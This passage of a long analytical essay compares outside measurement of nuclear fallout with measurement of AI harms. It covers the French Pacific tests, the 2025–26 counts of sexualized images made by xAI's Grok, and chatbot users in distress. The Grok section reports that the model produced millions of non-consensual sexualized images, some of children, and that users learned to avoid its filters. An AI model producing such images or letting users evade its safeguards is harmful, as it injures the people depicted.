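Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk did not peak until early 1964, because debris from earlier tests was still coming down. According to History News Network, the average level in baby teeth halved within four years of the ban. Radioactive decay alone would have removed about 9% in that time, so most of the decline came from less new fallout reaching the food supply. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, but the countries that had produced nearly all the fallout had stopped.

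The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing after the treaty. Underground explosions became routine, and some of them leaked. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a Soviet test in January 1965 whose debris the US Air Force collected in the Far East, and an American test in April 1966 that sent a radioactive cloud towards the Midwest. Officials put a herd of Nevada dairy cows on dry feed, the kind of precaution they had failed to take in the 1950s.

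The worst American leak came from the Baneberry test on 18 December 1970. The explosion opened a 315-foot crack in the desert, and a cloud rose to 8,000 feet. Radiation reached a camp with hundreds of workers, 86 of whom needed decontamination. Canada also detected particles in its territory. The United States then stopped underground tests for six months while it improved containment.

The treaty forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, but the United States counted gases as debris while the Soviet Union counted only particles. In early 1967 the Soviet ambassador asked Washington to stop raising leaks because opponents could use them against the treaty. Both governments came to follow what a State Department document calls a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicize leaks, and American newspapers stopped reporting US protests after October 1967.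 The governments again held most of the information about radiation from their tests.

Few people were pressing them for it. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but Boyer reports that only 16% did in 1965. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons became much rarer. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. The easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis explains part of this decline, but the treaty also removed the most visible sign of the arms race and the part of it that reached people's food. Higuchi adds that the treaty did little for people harmed by the earlier tests.

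### What would have happened without the measurements

The fallout data were only one cause of the treaty. They were already public when both powers resumed testing in 1961, and the 1963 agreement also depended on improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis and on Khrushchev's decision to stop seeking a complete ban. The treaty did not depend on any one survey. Without the St. Louis tooth survey, governments would still have known about contaminated milk, wheat and rice, and much of that evidence came from official laboratories.

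But without public measurements, the outcome would probably have been different. The illness of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew would still have caused an outcry, but officials could have treated it as an accident near a test site. They could not easily have said the same of strontium-90 in milk thousands of miles away. The United States and the Soviet Union would still have worried about China, Germany and the cost of the arms race, but those were reasons to seek a complete ban, which would probably have failed over inspections, as it did in 1963. There would have been much less reason to ban only open-air tests, and the weapons laboratories would have had less reason to develop the more expensive underground tests that made such a ban acceptable.

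Without public fallout measurements, the two powers would most likely have gone on testing in the open air for some years longer, perhaps until another thaw or until underground testing became more convenient. They might have signed the same treaty in 1963 anyway, because it was the one agreement they could verify without inspectors. But even that treaty would have relied on the secret fallout measurements that each side used to watch the other.

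## French tests in the Pacific: monitoring by other states

France refused to sign the 1963 treaty and tested in the open air over the South Pacific from 1966 to 1974. It had set off its first 17 bombs in the Algerian Sahara, 13 of them underground. In July 1962, the month Algeria became independent, it decided to build a new test centre at Moruroa and Fangataufa atolls in French Polynesia. The French Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026) counts 46 atmospheric tests there. Other accounts give 41, leaving out five safety tests, which checked that a bomb would not explode by accident.

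Government laboratories in New Zealand and Australia measured the fallout independently of France. Their results were reassuring, which was awkward for both governments because they wanted the tests to stop.

### Air, rain and milk

New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory in Christchurch expanded its Pacific monitoring network in 1966, before the first French test. A newspaper report that May, *Monitoring System For French Tests*, listed 12 planned stations for collecting rain and dust, from Tarawa near the equator to Raoul Island, north of New Zealand. Pumps in Fiji and Rarotonga would draw air through filters. The laboratory measured the total radioactivity of air and rain, the strontium-90 that had settled, and the iodine-131 in milk. In Australia, the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee ran the monitoring.

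*Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* (Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville, 2021) compiles the results. Between 1966 and 1974 the New Zealand laboratory made nearly 8,000 air measurements and 3,000 milk measurements, and Australia made 4,550 milk measurements. The French services made about 7,500 air measurements in French Polynesia but only 482 milk measurements, because Tahiti was the only island there that produced milk.

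The wind at Moruroa usually blew east, so the main cloud from a test went most of the way around the world before it reached Australia. Debris from the first Pacific test, Aldébaran, arrived in South America after 5 days, in Africa after 10 and in Australia after 14, by which time about 70% of its iodine-131 had decayed. Smaller clouds sometimes broke away and drifted west to the Pacific islands.

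The doses were low. A one-year-old in Australia who drank local milk received an estimated 0.43 milligrays to the thyroid in 1966 and no more than 0.16 in any later year. In New Zealand the highest annual figure was 0.17. The Nevada tests gave Americans an average of about 20 milligrays. Fallout on the ground added at most 0.007 milligrays a year in Australia, less than 0.5% of the natural background. Drozdovitch and colleagues estimate that outside French Polynesia the tests caused at most about one extra thyroid cancer per 100,000 people in ten years. Doses did not always fall with distance. In 1968 small children in Peru, which lay in the path of the main cloud, received more than those in Tahiti.

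The New Zealand laboratory told the public much the same at the time. It reported that levels of strontium-90 and other long-lived products had risen by about 50% in 1969 because of the French tests, but were still a small fraction of the permissible levels. The newspaper headlines in 1970 were *No Health Hazard From Radioactive Fallout* and *No health hazard from French tests*.

Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Samoa and Tuvalu told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that fallout had left them with "epidemics of cancers, chronic diseases and congenital abnormalities", in a submission quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The measured doses make French fallout an unlikely cause of such epidemics. But the monitoring stations did not cover every island in every year, and American and British tests had also contaminated the region.

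### The case before the International Court of Justice

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. France had pointed out in a diplomatic note that February that Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee had found no danger to Australians' health in any of its reports from 1967 to 1972. France argued that without proven damage it had broken no law. It also said that if Australia was accusing it of exceeding a limit on radioactive pollution, it could not see which rule set that limit.

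Australia's main claims could succeed even if no one was ill. It argued that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people "shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". The size of the dose did not matter to this argument, because Australia had to show only that French fallout had landed on its territory, which its monitoring stations could prove. It also claimed that all states had a right to be free from atmospheric tests, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas.

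France replied that the court had no jurisdiction, because in 1966 France had excluded disputes about national defence from those it would let the court decide. It sent nobody to the hearings.

On 22 June the International Court of Justice, by eight votes to six, issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the court had decided the case (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1973). The judges held only that, on the evidence, Australia might later prove irreparable damage; they did not find that the fallout was harmful. The order protected Australia's claim about fallout on its soil but not its claim about the high seas. New Zealand, which had asked for a halt to tests "that give rise to radio-active fall-out", obtained a similar order.

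France ignored both orders and exploded five more bombs that July and August. Iodine-131 again appeared in milk in both countries, although the Australian level peaked at about a fortieth of its 1966 high.

In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would end its atmospheric tests after that summer's series. On 20 December the International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. Australia had sued to end the atmospheric tests, so the judges said there was nothing left to decide. They ended New Zealand's case for the same reason. They never ruled on whether small deposits of fallout violate a country's sovereignty.

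Australia might well have lost on that question. Judge Petrén found no rule of customary international law against atmospheric tests that drop fallout on other countries. Judge Gros objected that Australia had approved of British and American atmospheric tests and taken part in them, so it could not call the same conduct unlawful when France did it.

### Protest voyages and the move underground

New Zealand also sent two frigates, *Otago* and *Canterbury*, to Moruroa in 1973, with an Australian ship to supply them. *The Pilaster Deployment*, Matthews's review for New Zealand's veterans' affairs office, describes the measurements on board. *Otago*'s crew watched a bomb of about 6 kilotons explode 20 nautical miles away and detected no radiation from it. *Canterbury* was near a second explosion, which was too small for the crew to see or hear, but the ship's air filters picked up traces of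 radioactivity a day later. The highest dose its crew could have received was 0.05 millisieverts.

Much of the personal monitoring failed because some of the crew had put their radiation badges through the laundry, and most of *Otago*'s badges travelled by helicopter next to a radioactive source that the scientist on board used to check his instruments. The other readings showed that the crews had received no more radiation than their families at home. The voyages were useful for publicity but added little to what the island stations already measured.

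Campaigners in neighbouring countries called for boycotts of French goods, and their governments protested through diplomatic channels. At first, neither worked. On 2 May 1973 the French government told its parliament that it did not intend to cancel or change the tests, whatever Australia and others said.

Meanwhile, according to the National Security Archive, a secret Pentagon programme called Nice Dog used the French tests to collect data on France's weapons and on the effects of nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty forbade the United States to take part in such tests, and in 1972 State Department officials objected that the programme amounted to doing so. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

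The timing of France's decision to stop atmospheric testing suggests that the option of testing underground mattered most. In June 1974 the president's office said the weapons programme had reached a stage at which France could move underground. France had begun testing underground in Algeria in 1961, and it went on to carry out 147 underground tests in Polynesia, the last in January 1996. These tests continued for more than 20 years despite protests. French agents sank Greenpeace's *Rainbow Warrior* in 1985, and there were further protests when President Chirac announced a new series in 1995.

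The opposition probably still had some effect. Without it, France would have had less reason to give up open-air tests as soon as it could, or to promise publicly not to resume them. China, which faced no such court case, tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The measurements proved that fallout crossed borders, which gave Australia and New Zealand a legal complaint of their own. In the argument about health, however, the measurements mostly helped France.

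### Doses in French Polynesia

The independent stations were far from the people who received the most fallout. Rarotonga, one of the closer ones, was 2,150 kilometres from the test sites. After a test called Centaure in July 1974, a one-year-old in Tahiti received an estimated thyroid dose of 3.8 milligrays, 20 times as much as a child in Samoa. Citing national security, France sent the United Nations only summaries of the detailed records from its own islands. It declassified the original reports in 2013.

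By then the records affected people's compensation. A French law of 2010 covers people who lived in the test areas and later developed any of the cancers on a list, now 23, and it presumes that fallout caused the cancer. But the compensation committee, known as CIVEN, could at first reject a claim if the risk was "negligible", and it rejected 97% of claims up to 2017. A law of December 2018 let it reject a new claim by showing that the person could not have received 1 millisievert in any year. For most civilians, CIVEN relied on dose estimates made in 2006 by France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, which also develops the country's nuclear weapons.

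*Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2022) checked these estimates against more than 200 declassified documents, focusing mainly on the Centaure test. Centaure's cloud rose to only 5,200 metres instead of the expected 8,500, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, where heavy rain brought the fallout down. About 80,000 people, two thirds of the territory's population, lived around the capital, Papeete.

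The CEA had based its estimate on fallout measured at Mahina, a station elsewhere on the island, and Philippe and colleagues made three changes to the calculation:

- The CEA had used the fallout measured at Mahina on 19 July alone. The total for the whole period was 1.36 times as high.
- It had assumed that Papeete received 0.13 times as much fallout as Mahina. The original map from 1974 puts the figure as high as 0.3, although the version published in 2006 shows a maximum of 0.2. Readings away from the roads were up to 30% higher still, which gives 0.39, or three times the CEA's ratio.
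- The CEA had given no margin of error for Papeete. Allowing for a typical error in the Mahina measurements raises the upper limit by a further factor of about 1.5.

The upper limit for radiation from the air and the ground therefore rises by

1.36 × 3 × 1.5 ≈ 6

The dose from food was more uncertain. The CEA had no measurements of vegetables from the Papeete market, so it used measurements from the market with the least contaminated produce on the island. Philippe and colleagues instead used figures for the most contaminated district, which multiplied the estimated dose from vegetables by 2.7. Together, all these changes raise the upper estimate for an adult in Papeete from 0.45 to 1.24 millisieverts.

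This is still less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, but it is above the legal threshold. The study also used weather records to simulate the cloud's path over islands where nobody had measured the fallout. It concludes that about 110,000 people, 90% of the population, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year, ten times as many as the 2006 estimates suggest. The other five tests it examined mainly affected a few hundred people on islands closer to Moruroa. For those tests, it finds that the CEA may have underestimated the highest doses by factors of 1.5 to 10.

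These figures are upper limits, and most people probably received less, since not everyone in Papeete ate vegetables from the worst district. But the law called for upper limits, because CIVEN had to show that a claimant could not have reached the threshold. Documents from the 1970s also put the 1974 dose in Papeete above 1 millisievert, so the French services' own earlier figures would have supported these claims.

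The CEA defended its 2006 work by saying it had used the highest measurements and fairly cautious assumptions. International experts accepted this in a review published in 2010, but they had assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. CIVEN later acknowledged that it had never checked them either.

A better argument against generous compensation is that a law covering everyone with a listed cancer would mostly pay for cancers that fallout did not cause. Philippe and colleagues estimate that the 110,000 people developed about 10,000 such cancers between 1975 and 2020, about a hundred times as many as the estimated doses would explain. But nobody can tell which of these cancers fallout caused, so the alternative is to turn away the people it did harm.

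Most of the corrections came from France's own measurements, and Drozdovitch and colleagues think the data from other countries independently support those measurements. The main problem was how the CEA calculated the published doses from the readings. It chose which days, ratios and vegetables to use, and outsiders could not check its choices until they had the original documents. When a tester holds the records, sound instruments are not enough, because outsiders also need the raw data while the people affected can still use it.

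Opening the archives also cannot supply measurements that nobody took. Schoenberger notes in *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* that France had just over 30 monitoring stations for 118 inhabited islands and atolls.

### The 2025 inquiry and the new law

A French National Assembly commission of inquiry reported in June 2025, after dozens of hearings and a visit to Polynesia. According to the Sénat's summary, the commission judged the 2010 law inadequate and said that the "negligible risk" rule and the 1-millisievert threshold had unfairly excluded victims to save money. It proposed compensating victims' relatives and repaying French Polynesia's health fund for treating the listed cancers. The Sénat also acknowledges that in its early years CIVEN applied an unsuitable model to incomplete or non-existent data.

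Both houses unanimously passed a bill based on the inquiry at first reading. The government then tried to rewrite it, but the National Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2026, as LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports. Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) adds that the law reopens rejected claims but tightens some residence rules for Polynesia.

The law abolishes the dose threshold. A claim now depends on where and when a person lived in the test areas and which disease they have, so CIVEN no longer needs the CEA's estimates to decide it. France had paid €108 million on 1,538 claims by the end of 2025. LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026) reports that the campaign group ICAN France expects that nearly 15,000 more people could now qualify, and Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible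 cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years.

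## Sexual images made with AI: outside counts and the response

Outsiders waited almost 40 years for France's records of fallout in Polynesia. In the winter of 2025–26, outsiders could within days count sexual images made with an AI model, because most of the evidence was on a public website.

Grok is a hosted model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and the account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. Many used it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos that other people had posted. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok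 picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it.

### Three million images, give or take

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool picked out photorealistic images of people in sexual poses, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It found 12,995, which gives a total of

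12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, and researchers checked the ages by hand. The same multiplication gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images.

Sampling error is only about 30,000 either way for the larger figure. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which rests on only 101 images and has a reasonable range of 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool could be more important than sampling error. Its F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, was 95%. If all of its errors were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if all were misses, about 3.3 million.

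The definition is a bigger problem than either because it includes ordinary swimwear. The center also did not look at the users' requests or the original photos, so some of the three million images may show people who agreed to the picture, or people who do not exist.

Conger and colleagues used a narrower definition and got a lower figure. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

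An earlier count found a similar share. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, made at the request of about 8,500 users, and used Google's Gemini model to classify them. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and four fifths of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images was consistent with this, but a sample that small can confirm a share only to within about ten percentage points. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Among these, Bouchaud found 30 images (0.15% of the collection) of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That share is less than a third of the share in the center's sample, but the dates and definitions differ. Bouchaud did not estimate a total because the collection was not exhaustive.

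Smaller studies looked at the requests themselves, which gave better evidence about consent. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 abusive requests, of which 72% concerned women. Because the centre selected only abusive requests, its figures cannot show how common the abuse was.

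Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, followed the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the company Peryton Intelligence put the peak at 199,612 requests on 2 January. The account was posting nearly half a million images on an average day, so Peryton must have counted only some of the requests for images.

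None of these people worked for xAI or needed its permission, but they could lose access to the data. The New York Times got its totals from a commercial service that collects posts from X. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German group, into similar images.

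### Whether the counts moved regulators

The dates partly support the objection that single images caused the outcry and the statistics came too late to matter. One early finding came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery. Its *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes pictures of girls that the charity's researchers had seen on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

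| January 2026 | Outside findings | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bouchaud: about half of 20,000 images show people in minimal attire | |
| 7 | Oh: 6,700 images an hour; Internet Watch Foundation: criminal images attributed to Grok | |
| 8–9 | | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opens an investigation |
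| 14 | | X restricts edits that undress real people; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 22 | Center for Countering Digital Hate: 3.0 million images; Conger and colleagues: 1.8 million | |
| 26 | | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The two large counts cannot have caused X's restrictions or Ofcom's investigation, which both came earlier. Ofcom's (2026) announcement referred to reports of what users were doing with Grok, and Ofcom did not need a total to open its case. Of the investigations in the table, only the Commission's came after the large counts, and it followed them by four days, which is very little time to prepare an investigation.

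Two smaller counts were already public when X first acted. Computer Weekly (2026) reported Ofcom's investigation together with Bouchaud's figures, so at least some readers learned of both at once. Individual complaints, press reports and early counts appeared within the same few days, and nobody can now separate their effects. Most likely, recognizable victims and a few shocking images started the response, and the counts then made it harder to dismiss such cases as rare. According to heise's *Analyses*, the full extent had been unclear until the two totals appeared.

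The totals mattered more in November 2026, when SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, said that the people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken its rules and worked to get around its safeguards. That may be true of the most explicit images, but it poorly explains a period when about half of the images the account generated showed people in minimal attire.

Measurement could work this quickly because researchers had much less to prove than they did with fallout. Strontium-90 in a tooth established exposure, but decades of research have still not settled how many people that exposure harmed. A sexual image made without consent is itself the injury, so no one had to compare death rates or wait for an illness to appear. The source of a picture on the Grok account was also clear, as it is with strontium-90.

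The victims could also be identified, and some of them sued, whereas no child in St. Louis could have shown that a particular bomb had made them ill. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The remedy also required little sacrifice, because X could refuse one kind of request and keep the rest of the product. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union believed their security depended on the weapons they were testing, but no government had a comparable reason to defend these images.

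### What the restrictions changed

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics' follow-up to its report by Bouchaud, measured the account again. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Most of this fall probably came before the restrictions of 14 January took full effect, so limiting the feature to paying users, or changes that X had not announced, must have caused much of it. Unlike public anger, repeated counts can test a company's promise.

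The follow-up also found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X. Users make those images in private, so outsiders can count only the ones that are posted. The public figures may therefore overstate how far the total fell. Similarly, nuclear testing moved underground, out of public view, after the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Apple and Google kept Grok in their stores, although their rules forbid such apps. X also promised to block images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever they were illegal, but SpaceDaily noted that it was unclear where this applied. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos on Grok's services, including some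 photorealistic images of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarizes WIRED's findings and adds that users had learned to avoid the filters.

### Eleven months of investigations

Regulators have been much slower than the people who counted the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had not yet issued a provisional finding.

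Ofcom can also ask a court to have a service blocked, but only while the service is still breaking the rules. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the head of Ofcom's online safety group concedes that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests a new power to order interim measures in urgent cases. As the law stands, a company that changes its product quickly can avoid a block without anyone deciding whether it broke the law.

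The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act had not produced a decision by early December either. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk, even though X had built it into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Like the AEC, X was judging the safety of its own activity, and it left out Grok, which later caused the trouble.

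In preliminary findings published before SpaceX sold shares to the public, Canada's privacy commissioner said that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start. The commissioner also said there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, mentions a further investigation, by the British Information Commissioner's Office.

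Lawsuits may cost the company more. In May SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them related to Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it had misled consumers about safety and given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. xAI sued a user in July. Dupré also reports that xAI sends tips about AI-made abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the center has said that more than 90% of them lack the information needed to act on them.

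### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

Most outsiders cannot measure AI-made child sexual abuse imagery directly, because looking for it is a crime. The researchers who counted Grok's images took care to avoid illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation is an exception, because its analysts may lawfully examine such images to have them removed. Technology companies provide much of its funding, so it is not wholly independent of the industry, but it does not answer to any one developer.

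The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that analysts assess every report, web address, image and video against the threshold for a criminal offence. They count each type separately, and one report can contain many images, so totals from different years are comparable only if they use the same unit.

The foundation's first study, in October 2023, covered a single dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-made images in one month. Analysts selected 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 were. The foundation confirmed 51 reports of AI-made abuse imagery in 2023 and 245 in 2024. It found 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

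The jump in videos came in a year when video generators improved greatly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also compares severity over two years. The largest group of criminal images, 47%, fell into Category C, the least severe in British practice, while 65% of the videos fell into Category A, the most severe. These figures cover only what analysts found. Nobody knows how many such images exist, or how much of the increase comes from better searching.

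The number of images made with open-weight models is also hard to determine. The foundation's 2023 study pointed mainly to these models, partly because forum users discussed the software they used, and partly because such models run on a person's own computer, where no company can refuse a request or keep a record. This is good evidence that offenders use open-weight models, but it does not measure what share of the images those models produced. The severity figures do not identify the model that made each image. The dark-web evidence against Grok also rests on what users said, and only the images on X came with a reliable sign of their origin.

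### The British and European laws

The British government promised in April 2024 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes, and two of the largest nudification apps soon closed to British users. The general election that summer stopped the bill. In February 2025 the new government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which made it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to make child sexual abuse imagery, with up to five years in prison. The government cited the Internet Watch Foundation's figures when it announced the offence. In this case a count came before the law, but the images were so plainly criminal that ministers might have acted on a few examples.

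The government later proposed an amendment to the bill that would let approved testers check, before a model's release, whether it could produce abuse imagery. Developers and child-protection groups could not safely do this, because a test that produced such imagery would be a crime. The change would let outsiders find the problem before there were any victims to count.

The European Union has gone further in regulating the supply of such systems. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers selling, supplying and using these systems (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A provider may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against making this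 material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

That is a narrow condition on release, because a developer can satisfy it by blocking a single kind of output and may then release a model of any capability. The British offence is narrower, because it covers tools designed for abuse but not the general models from which people adapt them. Even Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok within weeks. Like the 1963 treaty, which did not stop the weapons programmes, these measures restrict the most visible harm and let development continue.

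Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into such rules, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the European ban to cover misuse of these models explicitly. Their own count has a known denominator because it started from a fixed list of people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them. Of those 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. For many of the 50, they found only a named page or an old search result. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

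Shultz and colleagues also criticize European law for setting no deadline for removing such images, while new rules in the United States and Britain give platforms 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

The first check on the European ban came on the day it took effect, when researchers at Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which seemed to be offline, was subject to Estonian law. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but the Commission now has a figure to reduce. It has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep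 such tools from spreading.

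## Chatbots and users in distress: data held by the companies

Anyone could count the images that Grok posted on X, but conversations with a chatbot are private, and only the company that runs it can search them all. The possible harm to users in distress also resembles the harm from fallout more than the harm from those images did. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, a very small share show signs of a crisis, and a delusion or a suicide may look much the same whether or not a chatbot contributed to it.

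NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Before her death, the chat logs were probably the only record of those thoughts.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what share of its ChatGPT users show signs of distress. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly users at the time.

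| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

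Some users appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million. Others repeated OpenAI's figures in stronger terms. OpenAI wrote of "potential" suicidal planning or intent, but Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent".

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. The company called the results initial and warned that small changes in method could alter them considerably.

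Rare signs are hard to count because even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 999 people by mistake, more than half of everyone it flagged. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests for rare diseases, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Its announcement does not give the system's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the totals.

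The system may also miss people. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had let some harmful content through, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was. If the software behind the estimates has the same weakness, the true numbers could be higher.

Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that weekly users had grown to more than 900 million, but gave no new percentages. If the percentage of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, it would have amounted to about 1.35 million people.

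Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures on conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that it had happened in 0.048%. Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to a Sky News report quoted by Stephen, so the second figure represents about 720 of them. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

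These rates cannot be compared with OpenAI's, because one person may have many conversations in a week. They come closer to measuring harm, since they concern the conversation's effect on the user's beliefs, but the text of a conversation cannot show what happened to the user afterwards.

### How many users would be suicidal anyway

The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning are people in distress who use ChatGPT. They are not necessarily people whom ChatGPT harmed, because suicidal thoughts are common among people in general. In the US government's yearly household survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults report that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% report that they made a plan. If ChatGPT's users were like American adults, then in the course of a year about

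800 million × 0.05 = 40 million

of them would seriously consider suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

OpenAI's figure covers a single week, so the comparison depends on how many weeks of the year people have such thoughts. If each of the 40 million had them in one week of the year, about 770,000 users would have them in any given week. If each had them in ten weeks, the weekly number would be about 7.7 million. OpenAI's 1.2 million falls between the two.

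Planning is rarer than thinking about suicide, and OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent. If 1.5% of users made a plan in a year, and each spent about five weeks planning, the weekly share would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure. The match proves little, because the five weeks are an assumption, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, some are teenagers, and many people in distress never mention it to a chatbot.

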